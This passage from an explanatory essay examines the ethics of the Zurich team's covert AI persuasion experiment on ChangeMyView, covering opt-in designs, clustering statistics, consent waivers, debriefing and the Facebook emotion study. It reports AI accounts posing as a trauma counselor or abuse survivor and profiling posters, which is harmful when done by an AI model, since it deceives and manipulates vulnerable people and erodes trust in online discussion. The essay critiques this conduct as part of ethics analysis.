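| Half | 10.6% | 7.6% | 3.0 |

General suspicion therefore makes both the AI and human writers less persuasive. If readers can partly tell them apart, it hurts the AI more, and the experiment will understate the AI's advantage. The UK experiment on AI labels is compatible with a loss of up to about one sixth, but it involved an open chatbot. Readers might discount a moving personal story much more heavily if they suspect it is invented.

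Researchers could measure this bias. If the notice says only that AI replies *may* appear, it remains true in weeks when the researchers post none. Comparing the success of human replies in those weeks with their success before the notice would show the effect of suspicion alone. A long announced period would also give members time to relax, which would bring conditions closer to normal.

Even users who haven't been told about an experiment are becoming more suspicious of the accounts they encounter. MacGregor noticed one of the Zurich accounts before he became a moderator and took it for part of a foreign misinformation campaign, but he did not report it. A notice confirming that some accounts are bots does little to change the outlook of someone who already suspects it.

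A stricter version would replace the opt-out with an opt-in. Only posters who tag their thread "AI replies welcome" could receive one, and software would randomly choose which of those threads did. Everyone the AI tried to persuade would then have consented, and the study would still run on the real forum, with its usual audience and competing replies. This design would be slower. The Zurich team replied to roughly 1,000 posts in four months. If one in ten of those posters had opted in, the team would have had about 25 threads a month. At that rate, the 140 threads needed to confirm a difference as large as the one the team reported would take between five and six months, and the 640 needed under the pessimistic estimate of its success rate would take more than two years.

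### Statistics for threads and communities assigned together

In the opt-in design, each thread supplies one answer, from its original poster, so researchers can treat the answers as roughly independent. If they instead measure how a thread affects everyone who reads it, or how a notice affects a whole forum, the sample needs the same correction as the Thanksgiving forum, because readers of the same thread influence one another.

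The correction follows from the variance of an average. Let σ² be the variance of individual answers, and let ρ be the correlation between two people in the same thread. The average of *m* people combines *m* individual variances with *m*(*m* − 1) shared terms, each equal to ρσ²:

*variance of the average = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] ÷ m² = (σ² ÷ m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]*

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for independent people. The part in square brackets is the design effect, and researchers have to multiply their sample size by it.

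With 20 people per thread and a correlation of 0.05 between people in the same thread, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Even this small correlation nearly doubles the required sample, so an experiment that would need 1,000 independent participants needs 1,950, or about 98 threads instead of 50.

Unequal thread sizes increase the design effect, because one very large thread can dominate the average. On r/science, the median post that the moderators allowed had 2 comments, while the mean was 36. For unequal threads, *m* in the formula becomes the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Ten threads with 20 people each have a design effect of 1.95. If nine threads had 2 people each and the tenth had 182, the average would still be 20, but the design effect would be about 9.2.

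Adding people to the same threads eventually stops helping, because a group of any size provides no more information than 1 ÷ ρ independent people, which is 20 in this example. If researchers assign whole subreddits to conditions, a subreddit with a million members counts as at most 20 independent people at that correlation.

*Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment* illustrates how much clustering can reduce the effective sample size. The experiment built six subreddits for political discussion. Two offered payments for taking part, two emphasized civility and two were controls. With about 87 people in each subreddit and a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same subreddit, the design effect would be 5.3. The 173 or so people in each condition would then provide about as much information as 33 independent participants.

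A study that assigns whole communities to each condition cannot easily rule out luck if only a few take part. Four subreddits can be split into a treated pair and a control pair in six ways, so both treated subreddits would do better than both controls one time in six by luck alone. With four subreddits per condition, there are 70 possible splits, and every treated subreddit would do better than every control by luck only once in 70. A researcher who wants to compare announced AI replies with none in this way should therefore look for at least eight communities willing to take part.

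### The communities that say yes

Finding eight may be difficult. The Citizens and Technology Lab lists 11 projects that have used CivilServant in almost a decade, several of them on Wikipedia, and most tested things the communities themselves wanted to know. A study of AI persuasion is harder to ask for, because the forum loses some of its members' trust while the researchers get most of the benefit.

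The commenter who brought up Bok argued that the researchers could have started their own subreddit with permissive rules, though Reddit's terms would still have applied. That subreddit would probably have attracted too few posters, which shows how much the covert test depended on a community that other people had built and maintained without pay. Some of the difficulty in getting agreement comes with using their work.

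Communities that agree to experiments will also be unusual. They may have better-organized moderation, members who are more relaxed about AI, or both, and either could change how persuasive an AI reply is. Matias warns that the r/science results may not hold elsewhere, which is one reason he made the software available for replications. But this is a weaker argument for covert tests than it looks, because the Zurich team also studied a single unusual forum, and secrecy did not make that forum more typical.

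The most serious objection is that moderators could veto research that would embarrass them. A study of whether moderators remove one side's arguments, or whether a forum's leaders run fake accounts, needs to be independent of the people it investigates. Researchers can do much of that work by observing public posts, which interferes far less than sending people arguments, though some communities object to observation too, as in the r/schizophrenia case. An ethics committee could reasonably give a moderator's refusal less weight when the moderator is the subject of the study. ChangeMyView's moderators had a much stronger ground for refusal because they were protecting members who were the targets of the intervention.

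If moderators refuse permission, researchers can still show AI replies to consenting forum users in a private copy of the forum's pages. The researchers would not see how the real community would react, including whether regulars would challenge the AI's claims before the poster believed them.

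## Telling people after the experiment

Researchers who don't ask people beforehand can still tell them afterwards. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, written while its experiment was still running, the Zurich team promised to "appropriately disclose it to the community after it ends."

Debriefing normally follows a study that people chose to join, and explains what the researchers held back. After a covert field test, it also has to tell people that they were in a study. Zong (2018), in *Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface Designs for Debriefing Online Field Experiments*, coined the term "non-consented research" for such cases, because most writing on deception assumes that participants at least know they are in a study.

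Telling people afterward comes closest to getting their consent when researchers only collect records. Researchers can wait to analyze the records until people have had a chance to object, and delete those of anyone who does. In an experiment, researchers have already intervened by the time people hear about it. A poster who argued with an AI posing as a trauma counselor can withdraw their data, but the AI has already tried to change their mind.

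### The American conditions for skipping consent

The Common Rule, a set of US regulations, covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or support. It did not govern a Swiss university's study, but its conditions are a useful test because they are so explicit. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the wording in HHS's *UNOFFICIAL Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). An ethics committee may waive consent only if a study meets all five conditions:

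| Condition | The Zurich study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The research involves no more than minimal risk | The university called the risks minimal, but Hurst thought the invented counselor probably exceeded that level | Disputed |
| Researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver | Other designs could answer most of the question | Probably fails |
| If the research uses identifiable private information, it needs that information in identifiable form | The team had to reply to particular accounts, and profiling required their posting histories | Probably passes |
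| The waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare | The team guessed people's ethnicity and politics and broke rules that members relied on | Probably fails |
| Participants get relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate | The moderators told the forum, but the team did not notify posters individually | Partly met |

The Zurich researchers told the forum that the topic's "high societal importance" made their study crucial even though it broke the forum's rules. Under the Common Rule, that argument could help a study win approval, because a committee weighs a study's risks against its benefits. But it could not excuse the study from seeking consent, because none of the conditions for waiving consent concerns the importance of the research.

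Debriefing isn't always required either. Zong lists it as a condition of a waiver, but only "whenever appropriate", so a committee can decide that a study doesn't need it.

### Minimal risk and practicability

Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent and HIPAA Authorization* takes this to mean the daily life of the average person rather than the participant's. Someone who argues with strangers on ChangeMyView every night probably meets liars regularly, so another one adds little to their usual risk. But the average person rarely discusses sexual violence with somebody pretending to be a victim of it, so that deception is harder to count as minimal risk under UNMC's reading.

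The risk also varied widely between threads. One comment that Jaidka and Ahmed reproduce defends Costco's chicken and seems harmless. The team already had software that filtered out posts about recent events, and could have used it to filter out posts about abuse too. That would have made it much easier for a committee to accept the "minimal risk" claim.

According to guidance from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), the second condition concerns whether researchers could practicably conduct the study without the waiver, not whether they could practicably get consent. Getting consent from a thousand strangers may be difficult, but that doesn't meet the condition if a smaller study with willing people would answer the question.

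Whether a study can ask for consent depends on how narrowly the researchers phrase their question. If they want to know how persuasive AI replies are to people who don't know they are in a study, the question itself rules out consent. If they want to know whether AI replies change more minds than human ones, or whether profiling helps, consented experiments can answer it, and have. A committee that accepted the narrow phrasing without asking why it mattered would grant a waiver to any covert study. A study of the narrow question deserves a waiver only if being unaware of the study changes people's responses enough to matter, and the Zurich team had no evidence on whether it does.

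A committee can also approve a consent form that leaves something out, under the same five conditions. If leaving out the role of AI would make a study possible, the researchers don't need a complete waiver of consent.

The Common Rule exempts certain brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree in advance to take part. Deceptive experiments qualify only if participants have agreed to be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purposes of the research. Researchers must also have no reason to think that participants will find the experiment offensive or embarrassing. A debate on school uniforms with a disguised AI would probably qualify if the consent form warned participants that they might be misled, but a debate on rape probably would not.

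The Common Rule is also stricter than Zurich's current procedure about changes to a study. Under the Common Rule, researchers may not start a change before the committee approves it, except to remove an immediate hazard. If the moderators are right that the team switched to personalized arguments without going back to the committee, an American team that did the same would have broken this rule.

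### Psychologists' standards and European rules

The American Psychological Association (APA) sets out its members' duties in *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). The standards on deception took effect in 2003, before Facebook existed, and have not changed since. The APA has been revising the code, and *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a session on the current draft at the APA's August 2026 convention.

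The ethics code for psychologists allows research without consent in a few low-risk cases, such as anonymous questionnaires, observation of natural behavior and studies of ordinary teaching. Sending people persuasive messages from false accounts is not one of them. The code allows other research without consent only where the law or institutional regulations permit it, so the Zurich team would have had to rely on its university's approval.

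The standards on deception are more demanding:

- **Justification.** The expected value of the study must justify the deception, and no effective alternative without deception may be feasible. The Zurich study has the same difficulty here as under the Common Rule.
- **Distress.** Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause severe emotional distress. Most of the Zurich comments would pass, but an invented rape victim replying to a real one might not.
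- **Timing.** Psychologists must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. The Zurich team missed this deadline, since it contacted only the moderators, and only after it had finished.
- **Withdrawal.** Participants must be able to withdraw their data. The published accounts of the Zurich study do not describe any way for posters to do so.

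In Europe, the conditions Hurst gave in Horizons for research without prior consent are close to the APA's. They make debriefing compulsory, without the American qualifier "whenever appropriate."

Separately, Article 14 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation normally requires an organization that gets someone's personal data from another source to inform that person within a month. Researchers are exempt if informing people would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the study. A covert team could rely on the second exemption while its experiment is running, but hardly after it ends. Guesses about people's ethnicity and political views also probably count as sensitive data, which have extra protection. It is uncertain whether the regulation applied to the Zurich team, since Switzerland is outside the EU, although it can cover foreign organizations that monitor people inside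 the EU.

### How the Zurich disclosure unfolded

| Date | What happened | Who learned of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The team began posting AI replies | Nobody on the forum |
| During the experiment | The team wrote the abstract that promised disclosure | Readers of the abstract |
| 17 March 2025 | The team wrote to the moderators | The moderators |
| 26 April 2025 | The moderators published a post naming the accounts | Forum members who saw the post |
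| 28 April 2025 | Reddit's chief legal officer responded in public | A wider audience, through the press |

Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes the moderators' announcement, which described the message of 17 March as "part of a disclosure step in the study." So the team had planned to disclose the study. It kept its promise in a narrow sense, by telling the forum's moderators, who told everyone else 40 days later.

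Someone who got an AI reply in mid-November could find out only more than five months later, and only if they saw the announcement or the news. They also had to work out for themselves whether one of the listed accounts had replied to them. 404 Media reports that Reddit learned of the experiment only after it had ended.

By 30 April, the disclosure had become less informative because the public could no longer open the team's draft findings. Retraction Watch replaced the link with a copy it had saved. Posters who wanted to know what the researchers had learned from their threads had to depend on journalists.

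### The Facebook experiment

In the best-known earlier covert online experiment, the researchers did not debrief users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. The researchers found that the emotional words in users' own posts shifted very slightly in the same direction as their feeds.

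The study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in June 2014, with two authors from Cornell University. The authors argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

After a public outcry, *PNAS* published an editorial expression of concern, a formal warning that leaves a paper in place. The journal noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann pointed out that Facebook could easily have debriefed everyone by email or private message.

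Facebook's users never found out whether they were among the 689,003 people in its experiment. Posters on the forum the Zurich team used could at least check the moderators' list, and the team had intended to disclose its study. But the Facebook paper remains published, and the Zurich team gave up on publishing. The Zurich team fared worse despite disclosing more, partly because it had sent people invented life stories on someone else's site, whereas Facebook had rearranged real posts on its own. Disclosure afterwards can reduce the harm of an experiment, but people still judge what the researchers did.

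Surveys by the political scientist Scott Desposato support this interpretation. Adding a debriefing to descriptions of studies that lacked consent did not significantly change how acceptable people found the studies.

### What a good debriefing contains

Zong identifies two purposes of a debriefing, which are to inform people and to give them some control. For a covert persuasion experiment, that implies four things:

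1. **Individual notice.** Researchers send a message to each person who got an AI reply. It has to be easy to verify, for example through a page on the university's website, because a stranger's message about a secret experiment looks like a scam.
2. **Explanation.** The message links to the exact comment and tells the person that an AI wrote it, which claims in it were false, why the researchers didn't ask first and what they found. People whom the researchers profiled should also see the guesses about them.
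3. **Withdrawal.** The person can have their data removed, up to a stated date before publication.
4. **A route for complaints.** The message gives a contact who is independent of the researchers, such as the ethics committee.

The Zurich team did badly on the last point. Its members stayed anonymous, and when Retraction Watch wrote to their anonymous email address, it was referred to the university's press office. An upset poster would have struggled to find out whom to complain to, so the moderators complained on everyone's behalf.

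The message can include all four parts and still be short. It could begin, "On 12 January you posted about school uniforms on ChangeMyView. One of the replies came from an AI we were testing. It falsely claimed to be a teacher." A link could provide the rest. *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Wilson, 2012) cites a recommendation to keep online debriefing very short and give more information on request. The researchers ran a randomized trial of debriefing methods because nobody had compared them before, so the usual advice had little evidence behind it.

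Withdrawals can bias the results. Suppose 160 posters got generic replies and 27 of them awarded a delta, a rate of about 17%. Ten posters then withdraw their data. The rate among the rest is 18% (27 of 150) if none of the ten had awarded a delta, and about 11% (17 of 150) if all ten had. Researchers can't keep the outcomes of people who withdrew, but they should publish the number of withdrawals in each condition so that readers can calculate how much the withdrawals could have changed the rate.

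### How people respond to automated debriefing

A researcher can't write to thousands of people by hand, so Zong built a web application that automates most of the debriefing. It shows people a table of the data collected about them and a chart of the results, and lets them opt out. To test it, Zong spent about three months inviting 1,182 Twitter users who had received copyright takedown notices to take a paid survey. Very few responded, despite the payment.

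Matias, who created CivilServant, advised the project. The two later turned the application into a reusable tool and debriefed people from two real studies. Each person got a message with a link, logged in with their Twitter or Reddit account and saw the record of their participation. They could opt out by ticking a box, find the ethics board's contact details and leave feedback.

The Twitter study only observed people, counting their posts before and after a copyright notice. The Reddit study was a field experiment in a feminist discussion community, in which some first-time commenters got a private message. Community representatives helped design the experiment and approved the final plan.

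| | Twitter study | Reddit experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People the researchers tried to debrief | 4,766 | 1,342 |
| Accounts the message could reach | 3,631 | 1,177 |
| People who logged in | 3 | 10 |
| People who opted out | 1 | 3 |

On Reddit, 22 people replied directly to the message, more than twice as many as logged in. Some thanked the researchers, and others sent harsh criticism and profanity. Many replies were about the moderators, whom the recipients did not distinguish from the researchers. Several people complained that the moderators had banned them. The debriefing showed that some participants rejected the authority of the moderators who had approved the study.

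The researchers consider the low numbers compatible with success, because the message gave everyone who saw it a choice they would not otherwise have had. That is fair for low-risk studies like these, but people who didn't respond may have seen the message and not minded, distrusted the link, or never seen the message. Twitter had a filter that hid some automated notifications, which probably explains some of the missing responses there.

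What people would choose is very uncertain. On Reddit, 0.25% of those contacted opted out. Among those who logged in and saw their data, 3 in 10 did, with a confidence interval from about 11% to 60%. The people who logged in were probably more bothered than the rest, so the rate for the whole group is probably below 30% but above 0.25%.

The default therefore largely determines how much data researchers keep. If the Zurich team had debriefed 1,061 posters and got the Reddit response rates, about 930 would have been reachable, 8 would have logged in and 2 would have opted out. The team would have kept nearly all its data under an opt-out rule, but at most 8 threads under the Zurich faculty's current guidance, which requires express written consent after covert data collection. Posters on ChangeMyView would probably have responded more often because the forum was so angry, but an opt-in rule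 would still have left too little data to analyze.

The philosopher David Enoch's account of autonomy helps explain why silence is more acceptable in some studies than in others. He separates people's control over their own choices from their interest in not having others act against their deepest commitments. When people ignore a message, researchers don't learn what they would have chosen. But a study that only counts tweets is unlikely to go against anyone's deepest commitments, so their silence matters less. A survivor of abuse may care deeply about not confiding in a fake survivor, and researchers shouldn't treat that person's silence as agreement.

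### Whether debriefing undoes a change of belief

Telling people that they have read something false does not guarantee that they will stop believing it. In a 1975 study by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and got scores that had nothing to do with their answers. The experimenters then told them that the scores had been fixed in advance. Participants who had received high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than those who had received low scores rated theirs. One explanation is that people think of reasons for their success or failure, and still believe those reasons after learning that the score was fake.

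When the experimenters also explained in the debriefing how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, participants generally gave up the false beliefs about themselves. The Zurich announcement included no such explanation.

More recent misinformation research is encouraging. In 2023, Greene and Murphy, the two psychologists who defend withholding a study's purpose from volunteers, published a follow-up of 1,547 people who had read fake stories about COVID-19 and then received a detailed debriefing. A week later, false beliefs and memories about the stories had declined, and the stories' small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. Participants were also less likely to believe new fake stories. Some of the decline may have been ordinary forgetting. The participants had agreed to be in a study and got the correction promptly, whereas a ChangeMyView poster might get a general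 announcement months later.

There is less evidence on whether debriefing undoes AI persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues debriefed participants at the end of the session, and more than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later. Debriefing evidently doesn't erase AI persuasion, but the study doesn't show whether it reduces the effect, because changes in opinion fade anyway and everyone was debriefed.

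Researchers could find out by randomizing the order. Half of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot would rate their opinion and then get the debriefing, and the other half would get the debriefing first. The same would apply to a control group, and then

*share undone = 1 − (effect in people debriefed first ÷ effect in people debriefed last)*

If the chat moves opinion by 10 points overall but only 6 among people who were debriefed first, the debriefing undid 40% of the effect. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points and the two ratings correlate at 0.8, about 320 people per persuaded group would be enough to detect that 4-point gap, assuming the debriefing doesn't move the controls. Participants might say they changed back because the debriefing implies they should, so another rating some weeks later would be useful.

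A debriefing should not always try to reverse a change of view, though. If a poster gave up a view on school uniforms because of a sound argument, the argument is still sound after they learn that an AI wrote it. But if an AI posing as a teacher persuaded them by describing its classroom, they relied on false evidence and need to know that. To find out which case applies to them, posters need a message about the particular comment, not just an announcement that AI accounts were active on the forum.

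### People whom debriefing misses or hurts

Many people read a thread without posting in it, and researchers have no list of them. The team could have edited its comments to say that an AI had written them, which would have informed later readers but not people who had already read the comments and moved on. The team could no longer do this once Reddit suspended the accounts.

Researchers also can't contact people whose accounts no longer exist. The automated messages failed to reach 12% of the participants in the Reddit experiment and 24% of those in the Twitter sample. In the Zurich study, more than half of the posts had disappeared, although some of the people who wrote them presumably still had accounts. Anyone who deleted their account because of an AI reply would be among the people who most need a debriefing, but researchers probably couldn't reach them.

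The news can also be distressing. Someone who found comfort in a reply from a supposed fellow survivor may feel worse after learning the truth. The APA's code allows psychologists to delay or withhold information for humane reasons if they take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. Some researchers have decided against debriefing people who had shown a strong wish to be left alone, or who had a record of harassing others online and might turn on the researchers. These are reasons to choose the wording carefully and offer support, and occasionally to say nothing. But a team that would rather not admit what it did could use them as an excuse, so an ethics committee should decide.

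Disclosure can also damage the forum. Fiesler told her followers that the Zurich study was not low-risk and had "resulted in harm", citing the discussion under the moderators' post. A commenter on Retraction Watch argued that people's trust had been "deceptive and misplaced to begin with," and that the results were worth any negative fallout. Another said that if AI text became common, they would stop letting online discussions change their mind, because they would have no reason to think the text reflected anybody's experience.

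A covert test on a forum harms its members whether or not the researchers disclose it. Much of the loss of trust came from learning about the experiment. Keeping it secret might have caused less visible harm, but members would have gone on trusting accounts that didn't deserve it. Debriefing a thousand posters one by one would have respected them more than the public announcement did, but the news would still have reached everyone else within hours.
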